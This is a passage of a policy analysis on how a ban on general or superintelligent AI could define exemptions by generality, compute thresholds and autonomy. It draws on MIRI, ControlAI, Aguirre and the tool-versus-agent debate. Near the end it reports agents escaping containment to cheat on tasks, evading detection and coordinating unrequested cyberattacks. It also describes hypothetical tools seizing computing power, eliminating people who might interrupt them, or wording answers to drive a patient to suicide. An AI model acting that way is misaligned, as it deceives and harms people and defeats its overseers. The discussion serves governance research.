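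This uncertainty is easier to accept in the AI Act, where classifying a model as general-purpose brings duties such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. A developer who faced a ban, and perhaps prison, would want more certainty about how a model would be classified before spending millions on training it.

American courts have had to interpret similar words. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* describes a dispute over a statute on "small electric motors". The Department of Energy applied it to motors of up to 3 horsepower, and a trade association argued that motors between 1 and 3 horsepower were too powerful to be small. A federal court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

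Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court abolished that rule in Loper Bright, but Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it concludes that Congress must now settle its definitions of AI in the statute itself. But an American ban that used only the phrase "significant generality" would leave its meaning to judges, who might disagree with the regulator and with each other. A better draft would explicitly empower the regulator to set the measure of generality and would list the factors it must consider.

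### Two ways to measure generality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and score an agent π as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives the agent rewards. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The formula multiplies each expected reward by a weight that halves with every extra bit of K(μ), then adds up the products over all environments that a computer could simulate.

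An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. A program that plays perfect chess and fails everywhere else scores close to zero, because chess is a single, fairly complicated environment. An agent that does moderately well in many simple environments scores much higher. The formula therefore favors breadth without requiring a list of the tasks that matter.

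No court could use the measure directly, because it covers infinitely many environments and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can calculate K. The value of K also depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program, so opposing experts could get different scores by choosing different languages. Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation in 2011 that tests agents on a random sample of short programs. An expert could compute that score, but it measures success in tiny artificial environments, so a judge could learn little from it about whether an AI could persuade a bank clerk to transfer money.

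*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song and many colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, Hendrycks and his colleagues wanted to standardise a term that had become a "constantly moving goalpost". The paper takes its ten domains from a psychological theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

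Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total score. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, released in 2023, a score of 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a little under 60 percent. Both models' scores were very uneven across domains, high in general knowledge and near zero in storing long-term memories.

A court could use such a score much as it uses a blood alcohol reading. The statute would have to specify the version of the tests, the pass mark, the testing body and any tools that the AI may use. Experts could then repeat the tests and argue about errors. But only a finished model can be scored, so a developer could not use the score to determine beforehand whether a training run would be legal.

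The score also stops at human level. An AI gets at most ten points for mathematics whether it matches a good student or surpasses every living mathematician, so the total cannot distinguish human-level AI from superintelligence. A ban would need harder tests in each domain, as well as tests of abilities that the ten domains measure only indirectly, such as persuasion and hacking.

### An average score and a count of domains

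Suppose a regulator scores two AI systems from 0 to 100 in each of the ten domains. System A scores 90 in six domains and 5 in the other four. System B scores 65 in all ten. The legislature is considering two rules. One permits an AI if its average score is below 60. The other permits an AI if it scores 80 or higher in at most five domains.

| | Average score | Legal if the average must be below 60? | Domains at 80 or more | Legal if at most five may reach 80? |
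|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 56 | Yes | 6 | No |
| System B | 65 | No | 0 | Yes |

In the average, low scores in System A's four weak domains offset high scores in its six strong ones. If the weak domains are working memory, storing memories, retrieving them and hearing, System A might still be better than most professionals at reading, reasoning and mathematics. But it would forget what it did yesterday, which would seriously handicap an office worker and probably also an AI trying to escape control. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total score can hide a crippling gap in memory.

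But a developer might be able to fill that gap with little effort. Suppose a scaffold lets System A save notes and search them later, raising its scores for storing and retrieving memories from 5 to 50 each. Its average rises from 56 to 65, which makes it illegal under the first rule even though the model hasn't changed. A regulator who tested only the model without the scaffold would miss this.

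Counting domains better matches the concern behind a ban, because it responds to a combination of strong abilities and ignores weaknesses that software might repair. However, a developer could evade this rule by keeping the score in a sixth domain at 79. A drafter could apply both rules, but that would ban System B as well as System A, even though System B is no better than a fairly competent person at anything. The choice depends on whether the legislature wants to stop AI that could take over most human work or AI that is exceptionally strong in several fields.

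### The limit in "A Narrow Path"

ControlAI's "A Narrow Path" proposes four safety conditions. The one on generality would keep every AI below "superhuman level at general tasks". Narrow systems could still be superhuman at specific tasks. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures better than any person, but predicting protein structures is not a general task.

The condition expresses an aim, and a statute would have to define at least two of its terms. "Superhuman" could mean better than an average adult, better than the best expert in each subject, or better than all of humanity working together. "At general tasks" could mean at all of them, at most of them, or on average, and the System A example shows how much depends on that choice.

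ControlAI's shorter policy papers do not settle these points. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* turns the condition into a prohibition on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and would apply safety rules to models above certain computing thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks". It names no benchmarks and leaves the regulator's AI Safety Board to define the thresholds. ControlAI's submission to the United States government describes AGI both as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do and as AI that can "match or exceed humanity at every economically valuable task". The second description leaves out intellectual tasks that nobody pays for, but sets a higher standard because humanity as a whole includes the best expert in every field.

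If the prohibition applied only to AI that beat humans at every task, a developer could comply by leaving its system bad at one thing, such as writing limericks. If it applied to any AI that beat an average adult on most tests, it might forbid models people already use. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that AI already surpassed human performance in many general tests of intellectual ability, including some of high-level reasoning.

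In the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, Miotti acknowledges that researchers have no way to measure intelligence and cannot place an AI on a scale from mouse to human. He compares this to the study of temperature before it could be measured reliably. He regards computing power as the best proxy until a measure exists, though not one to rely on alone. ControlAI's papers accordingly require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold a company could apply without knowing what "general intelligence" means.

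The submission adds a safeguard against treating a general model as narrow. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would need a separate licence and have to declare the purposes and sectors of use. ControlAI says this would stop a company from developing a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use. The company would still have to satisfy the rules for the underlying model.

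### The theorem prover

Mathematics looks ideal for an exemption because it is one domain, software can check the results, and a proof does not act on the world. A ban that measured generality by the number of tasks a system can currently do would exempt a theorem prover, even one that surpassed every human mathematician.

Some provers are also narrow internally, with no general model behind them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, combined a rule-based program with a language model trained from scratch on about 100 million artificial geometry examples. It solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, a contest for the world's best school students. The language model had learned only a formal notation for points, lines and circles, so it could not write ordinary text such as a letter.

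Later systems made the line between narrow and general AI harder to draw. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which combined a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. The same kind of model can also draft a contract or debug a program.

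An exemption for "theorem provers" could therefore cover both a small geometry program and a frontier model with restricted output. For example, a company could let a frontier model answer only in Lean and reject every answer that the checker cannot verify. As with the parcel company's chatbot, the underlying model would still be general, and the company could remove the restriction in an afternoon. So a ban should require an assessment of the model's other abilities. It could also require the developer to show that it had trained the model only on formal mathematics, which would exempt AlphaGeometry but not the general models.

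A prover trained on mathematical papers would be harder to classify. The papers are in human languages and contain history, jokes, acknowledgements and arguments about computers and physics, so the model would learn some English and some facts about the world. To decide whether it had become general, the regulator would have to test how much it could do or quickly learn outside mathematics.

### Whether superhuman skill can stay in one domain

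In 2015, Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that developers could build AI systems that are superhuman in one domain and incompetent elsewhere. His examples include systems that prove theorems, design computer hardware or engineer hypersonic aircraft. He assumes a difficult situation in which AI can already improve AI rapidly, nobody understands how the resulting systems work, and people will use them anyway.

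Drexler's method separates the ability to learn from knowledge. Developers tell a powerful AI to rewrite a general learning system in the most compact form that can still pass a range of learning tests. Drexler calls this "intelligence distillation", which differs from the now common practice of training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Because facts take up space, the rewriting should remove vocabulary, history and any detailed plans for acting in the world, leaving a system that knows very little but can still learn almost anything.

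The developers then train separate copies of this learner, each on audited material about a single subject. They can compress a trained copy again to remove its ability to learn, and restart it from the same saved state before every task so that it retains nothing from earlier tasks. They can also restrict its inputs and outputs to the notation of its field, such as mathematical expressions. Formal mathematics suits this approach well because a theorem about prime numbers contains no information about politics or geography.

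Drexler's finished specialist would be narrow on all three counts. But his method first requires AI that can improve AI, then a superintelligent general learner, and a ban on superintelligence would forbid both. Exempting the specialist would not help a developer who could not legally make the learner. Drexler was proposing a way to reduce the danger once such AI existed. His argument supports an exemption mainly where developers can train a specialist directly, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaGeometry.

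He also acknowledges that the method does not guarantee safety, because somebody could combine safe specialized systems into a dangerous one. This is a problem for any exemption that looks at each component separately. He adds that circuit design and strategic planning are on a continuum, since both involve working out how to achieve a goal. An AI that is very good at designing circuits might therefore have some of the planning ability that people feared in a general system, though it could do little with that ability without knowledge of the world.

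The main objection to Drexler is that the best specialists may need broad competence. A mathematician who has read widely can borrow a method from physics, and a doctor must understand what patients mean as well as read their scans. Broad training may help AI in the same way. A company can also spread the cost of one large model over thousands of uses, so it may prefer to adapt a general model even where a specialized one would work equally well.

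The Olympiad results give this objection weak support. AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together reached only silver-medal level in 2024, and the general models reached gold a year later. But the general models faced different problems and benefited from another year of research, and nobody held computing power and mathematical data equal while varying the breadth of training.

Specialised AI systems outperform general ones in some fields. Dedicated chess programs easily beat general language models, and AlphaFold predicted protein structures far better than any chatbot of its time. Chess programs can play unlimited practice games with exact scores, and AlphaFold could learn from a large collection of protein structures determined over decades of laboratory work. A specialised system can learn most of what it needs from such data. Breadth probably helps more in medicine, law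 and teaching, where the task depends on what people say and want.

Exempting only narrow AI would therefore limit some fields more than others. Structural biology might lose little, but a hospital that wanted an AI to talk with patients would have to use a weaker general model, if the ban allowed one at all.

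## Exempting AI below a computing threshold

Drafters can avoid judging a model's purpose or breadth by exempting any AI whose training took less than a certain amount of computation. Nobody fears arithmetic itself, so this is only a proxy. But developers have made their models more general and more capable largely by spending more computation on training them, and a developer can work out the amount before training starts. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the standard approximation:

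training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments or other small units of data it trains on. Alibaba trained its Qwen3-4B model, which has 4 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, so the run took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A company has to choose both numbers before it can book the chips, so it knows in advance whether the run is legal.

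Outsiders can roughly check how much computing power a large training run uses, because it needs thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips hard to hide, given its size and power use, and think intelligence services can probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He adds that manufacturers could build chips that need a new licence after a set number of operations, so a regulator could stop a run by withholding the licence.

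Scher and colleagues consider a limit on computation second best to a limit on what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They point out that arms-control negotiators have accepted similar indirect limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which made it harder to develop larger warheads.

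### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

The draft treaty leaves training below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, requires approval up to 10^24 and forbids anything larger without an authorised carve-out. American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval for runs in the middle range. For models that predate the treaty, the draft prohibits further training above 10^23 FLOP.

The draft also specifies how to count operations. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Developers must count either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher, so they cannot halve the total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

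These thresholds fit together with a limit on unmonitored hardware. Owners must keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Each chip can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 such operations per second, which gives:

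16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

Someone with an undeclared cluster would therefore have to run it for an unusually long time to reach the main cap. The owner could more easily break the limit for existing models in secret, because the same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days.

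Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained below it with the methods of mid-2025 to be safe, and they wanted some margin in case methods improved. The cap was slightly below the training compute of strong models at the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the law counts only a new model's own training, the cap has these effects on the test systems:

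| System | Legal to train? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes, at AlphaFold's scale | Its training took far less than 10^24 FLOP |
| Large genome model | No | The largest version of Evo 2 exceeds the cap |
| Self-driving car | Depends on the size of its model | The cap ignores what the model is for |
| Customer-service chatbot | Not with a new frontier model | The company could use an existing or smaller one |
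| Coding agent | Not with a new frontier model | An existing model with a better scaffold is legal |
| Mathematical theorem prover | A small geometry prover is legal | A new frontier model that writes proofs is not |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, with existing language models | Its search changes programs, not the models' parameters |
| Small distilled general model | Yes | The count leaves out the larger model's training |

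### Aguirre's caps and existing law

Aguirre proposes a much higher cap, 10^27 FLOP, along with a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running an AI system. About 100,000 H100s working at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic would reach the second limit. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times MIRI's because it has a more limited purpose. He expects the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He doubts that a cap would prevent an AGI capable of serious harm unless it were very low, and relies on strict liability and safety regulation for that. Under the liability rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, developers could claim a safe harbour for models below a further threshold, at least ten times lower than the caps. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to stop general AI from becoming much more capable,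 so they need a cap near the level of the models of 2025.

Legislators already use compute thresholds, but to impose rules milder than a ban. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A separate indicator of 10^23 FLOP helps regulators decide whether a model is general-purpose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. Developers above that level must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and the largest companies have heavier duties.

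| Source of the rule | Training threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 FLOP, for existing models | Prohibition |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | Licence |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties to manage risk |
| California and New York | 10^26 operations | Duties to publish and report |
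| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition |

None of the laws in force bans a model because of its training compute. They show that legislators will accept a compute threshold and that companies can apply one, but companies would dispute how compute is counted much more if they had to abandon any model above the threshold.

### How progress erodes a fixed cap

If algorithmic progress (more efficient training methods) cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now will match the capability of a run of 10^24 × r^3 FLOP today. Estimates of r vary widely.

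The lowest of three prominent estimates comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the computation needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which Scher and colleagues round to 3. The confidence interval corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year, close to the range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

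*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6 a year. The paper combines results from many tests into a single capability score C, and relates it to training computation F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average k for three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, so the computation needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k varied widely across the three generations, so estimates of this factor ranged from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

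MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least training computation. The computation needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year across levels, or 60 a year in an average with subjective weights. The author's forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. These figures include gains from training after the main run, which Ho and colleagues did not focus on. They may also be too high as a measure of training efficiency, because newer models often use more computation when they answer and their developers may have tuned them to familiar tests.

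| Yearly gain | Source | What 10^24 FLOP buys after three years, in today's terms | Range implied by the source's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 to 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.2 × 10^26 | 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^29 |
| 16 times | MIRI | 4 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^30 |

At the lowest central estimate, 3 times a year, a developer who obeyed MIRI's cap could in three years match a model that would take 27 times as much computation to train today. At 6 times a year, the equivalent computation would exceed the threshold in the California and New York laws, and at 16 times a year it would exceed Aguirre's cap. After about six years at the lowest rate, or two and a half at the highest, MIRI's cap would permit models as capable as those Aguirre's cap permits today.

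The calculation assumes that progress continues at its past speed. A ban might slow it even without restricting research, because researchers could no longer test ideas on very large models. Past gains also depended on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that ten years of progress may have made runs of 10^16 FLOP only about 20 times more efficient, while an earlier study estimated an overall gain of 22,000 times. This suggests that a rate measured on frontier models could exaggerate the gains in very small runs. But a run at MIRI's cap is a hundred million times larger than a 10^16 FLOP run, so the finding gives little reason to expect the cap to last.

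Training efficiency can also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, by itself made training 7.2 times more efficient, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who lowered the cap on a fixed schedule could be far too strict for years and then suddenly too lenient.

Lowering the cap also has practical limits. If the agency had to cut it by a factor of 3 each year to keep the same level of capability out of reach, the cap would fall from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. If the agency reduced the hardware limit in proportion, the 16 unmonitored H100s would shrink to about 0.6 of one, and inspectors would have to track individual chips. Faster hardware makes this worse, as Aguirre acknowledges, because a given amount of computing power fits into fewer machines. Scher and colleagues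 warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and say it would be wrong to monitor them even if it were possible.

They therefore propose to ban research that makes training more efficient. Otherwise, they argue, developers who could no longer use more computation would improve their models through better methods. A successful research ban would keep the cap useful for much longer, but the cap would then depend on a rule far harder to enforce than a limit on arithmetic steps.

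Better data could undermine the cap even if researchers stopped inventing algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured gain may come from better data quality. MIRI's draft partly addresses this, because its whitelist applies to methods of selecting and generating data. But a developer might still use an approved method on a better collection of textbooks, which is hard to describe as forbidden research.

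### The small distilled model

A small distilled model gets much of its ability from the larger model it was distilled from, so counting only its own training run understates the computation used to produce it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason.

MIRI's draft counts the computation that adjusts a model's own parameters. When a student model is distilled from a teacher model, none of the draft's definitions includes the teacher's computation. A student with 1 billion parameters can train on about 1.7 trillion tokens before it reaches the 10^22 FLOP threshold, so anybody could distil a model of that size without approval. For larger students, the agency could leave distillation off the whitelist.

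Aguirre would count the compute used to train both a teacher model and its student. If the teacher took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the student 10^22, the student would count as 3.01 × 10^24 FLOP and be illegal under a 10^24 cap. This prevents a student from being exempted just because its own training used little compute. But like a test of generality, it also forbids a small model that may be too weak to threaten anyone.

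Such a rule is also hard to apply to ordinary training data. Aguirre would trace the computation back through every AI model that contributed to the data, stopping only where a human had significantly changed the material. A developer who collects a billion web pages cannot know which of them an AI wrote or how much a person edited them. The law could exempt text written before a certain date, but developers would have trouble training models on recent events.

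The danger from distillation depends mainly on which teacher models are available. A student model generally inherits abilities from its teacher and rarely goes far beyond them, so distillation is more likely to spread existing capabilities than to create a superintelligence. If a ban stopped new large models, developers would have to distil existing ones.

### Open models released before the ban

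A threshold on future training will not remove models that people have already downloaded, so MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant only to prevent large improvements to those models.

For the biggest of these models, 10^23 FLOP is a small amount of extra training. Meta used about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Another 10^23 FLOP would be enough for only about 41 billion more tokens, an increase of 0.3 percent.

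A little further training can still change a model's abilities. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 further to make R1, a reasoning model that works through problems at length before answering. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and V3 about 3 × 10^24. Based on these rounded figures, the conversion probably took several times 10^23 FLOP, so the limit would have prevented it. At the lowest rate of progress in the table, though, a conversion that took 7 × 10^23 FLOP would fit under the limit within two years.

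A ban's start date therefore matters as much as its computing threshold. Each stronger open model that a company releases before that date gives everyone a better starting point for further training and a better teacher model for distillation. Legislators can't undo this by setting a lower threshold later.

### Heavy computation at run time

A limit on training computation doesn't count the computation used to run a model. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues tested this on DNA in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Their model proposed many short stretches of DNA, other programs predicted how well each would produce a desired pattern in a cell, and the search continued from the most promising ones. The predicted results improved steadily with more computation,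 without further training.

MIRI's draft sets no cap on running AI. It lets the agency restrict chip speeds and the connections between chips, but mainly so that inspectors can distinguish running AI from training it. Scher and colleagues accepted this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warn that discovering how to use computation much more effectively at run time would be a major risk to the agreement, and cite OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign of this. Their argument weakens as more capable models come into use before the treaty begins.

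Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second addresses this problem, but it is generous. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. In ideal conditions, a system at Aguirre's limit could produce 1.35 billion tokens per second, enough for about 13 million copies of the model writing 100 tokens per second each. Even if real hardware achieved only a tenth of that rate, the limit would allow more than a million copies to work together.

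His second restriction applies the 10^27 cap to all the computation that goes into an output, including the training of the models involved. A system running at the maximum speed would reach the cap in about 116 days. The cap would stop an AI from working on one problem indefinitely, but a company could still run several unconnected systems, each within the limits.

Drafters could set a lower limit on the computing power used to run AI, but it would be hard to apply to popular services. A company that answers questions for 100 million people needs enormous computing power even if each answer takes little. The law would have to distinguish many separate conversations from one large system whose copies share their results. Aguirre's definition attempts this by tracing which computations could affect a given output. Inspectors applying it would need to know how information moves inside the data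 centre, which is harder to observe than the number of chips.

### Splitting and merging training runs

Developers could also divide a large run into smaller ones. MIRI's draft applies its thresholds to each training run and does not explicitly add up successive runs on the same model. A developer could therefore add 9 × 10^22 FLOP of training to a model in ten runs of 9 × 10^21 without reporting any of them, although the agency would almost certainly object if it found out.

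The runs could also take place at the same time. Twenty groups could each train a copy of a model on 16 chips and then average the copies' parameters. Alternatively, each group could train its copy on a different subject, and each question would be sent to the most suitable copy. Combining the copies either way takes very little arithmetic. The result would probably be worse than a single run with the same total computation, but no group would have needed a declared facility.

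The draft partly prevents this. It bars owners from networking small clusters to get round the hardware limit, moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring, or using small clusters for prohibited training. It also restricts research into distributed training. But people who train separately and exchange only the finished models might argue that they have neither networked their chips nor conducted a prohibited run.

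Aguirre's accounting deals with the problem more directly by counting every computation that could have changed the final output, however many runs or owners it involved. But it excludes models that developers train and then discard on the basis of human judgement, so a company could train a hundred versions and count only the best. MIRI's definition includes large searches over training settings. A statute could combine Aguirre's total with MIRI's treatment of searches, so that developers count everything that helped to produce the final model, including failed attempts.

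### The genome model

A low cap can forbid models like Evo 2. Brixi and colleagues trained its largest version, which has 40.3 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. They estimate that the training used 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice MIRI's cap. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) says the training took several months on more than 2,000 H100s.

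The model is useful in medicine. In tests on variants of BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, it predicted with over 90 percent accuracy which mutations were harmless and which might cause disease. The developers also hope it will help design gene therapies that act only in certain cells. It was trained only on DNA, so it cannot write ordinary text or persuade people to give up control of it.

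Evo 2 would remain in use under the cap because its developers have released it openly, but they would need the agency's authorisation to train a successor of the same size. Brixi and colleagues estimate that training ESM 3, a large protein model, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also put it over the legal limit, by 7 percent. The error in the estimate is probably larger than that margin.

A smaller model might be a substitute for some purposes. Brixi and colleagues also trained a version of Evo 2 with about 6.5 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that took 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within MIRI's monitored range. But the larger version was more sensitive to deletions in certain RNA genes, so researchers using the smaller one would lose some accuracy. The whitelist could also restrict the smaller version, because both use a new network design that the agency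 would first have to approve.

A government might also want to supervise Evo 2 because of biological dangers unrelated to superintelligence. An American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set a separate threshold for biological models. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded the biological threshold, so its developers would have had to report their safety measures to the government, but they could still have trained it.

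The conflict between safety and medical research gets worse as progress in AI erodes the threshold. If the agency lowered MIRI's cap 27-fold to offset three years of progress in language models, even the smaller version of Evo 2 would exceed it, whether or not genome models had become more dangerous.

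## Exempting AI that does not act on its own

Training a large genome model takes a lot of computation, but the finished model only returns sequences and scores, and a biologist decides what to do with them. Drafters could keep such models legal by exempting any AI that does not act on its own, however large or general it is. Supporters of a ban fear an AI that pursues aims nobody gave it and resists attempts to stop it, and a program that only responds to queries seems unable to do either.

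Recent incidents are a reason to concentrate on autonomy. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, described several in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal, had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had requested.

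### The argument over tool AI since 2012

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed that general AI could be a tool instead of an agent. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit now called MIRI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver may follow or ignore it.

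Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by a single step. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. The tool then reports that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. The blog post *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing all humans or curing all diseases. Someone reading a tool's report could reject the first plan, but an agent would execute whichever plan scored higher.

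Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, so he expected general AI to work as a tool by default. He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals, and replied that the world would then need security measures against launching unsafe ones. A ban that exempts tools is one such measure.

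Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that reporting a plan is harder than it sounds. If a chess computer recommends a move and the player asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of continuations. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence that will supposedly produce a cancer cure, people may not even be able to check how the resulting protein folds.

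Programmers could require understandable explanations, but the AI would then be selecting its words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI answers that he will certainly die soon. Although it has only answered a question, the AI has predicted that he will kill himself on reading this, which would end the disease at no cost.

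Yudkowsky also disputed that software usually waits for human approval before acting. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs buy shares without it, because human advice would cost too much or add too little. Any statute that relies on human approval depends on what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to state this gain precisely and had made little progress.

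The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), which is that a tool could cause harm before it reported anything for a human to reject. A programmer might specify only what counts as success and leave the software to search for a solution. If the search is sophisticated enough, the software may plan how to carry it out, and that plan could begin with acquiring more computing power and eliminating people who might interrupt. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build such a system as an agent from the start, because programmers could more easily see which criteria would determine its output.

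Bostrom's scenario requires the software to have some means of acting while it searches. A program on an isolated computer with a fixed time limit cannot rent more machines unless it finds a security flaw or persuades somebody to help. An exemption for tools should therefore restrict what the software can access while it runs as well as what happens to its answer. Bostrom also warned that a perfectly obedient question-answering AI could give its operator immense power, which limits on autonomy would not prevent.

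Large language models have since supported parts of both positions. They learned to answer questions on almost any subject by predicting text, without anyone programming a goal into them, much as Karnofsky expected. But their calculations are not the transparent list of options and scores he described, and a short program can turn their answers into actions.

### Whether tools will turn into agents

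The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a world of tool AI is unstable because agents will be better than tools at both acting and thinking. If he is right, companies will push against the limits of an exemption for tools for as long as it exists. His argument has several premises, which can be disputed on different grounds.

Branwen first argues that customers prefer results to advice. A traveller wants to arrive more than to receive excellent directions, and an investor wants profit more than advice about which share to buy. But people accept restrictions on convenience when everybody faces the same ones, such as needing a prescription for antibiotics. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

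He then points out that people are slow. Under Amdahl's law, if a human takes a fraction h of the total time in a process, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed. This delay is serious in trading but minor in much of medicine. A clinical trial may last six years, so a week spent reviewing the AI's choice of drug would add about 0.3 percent.

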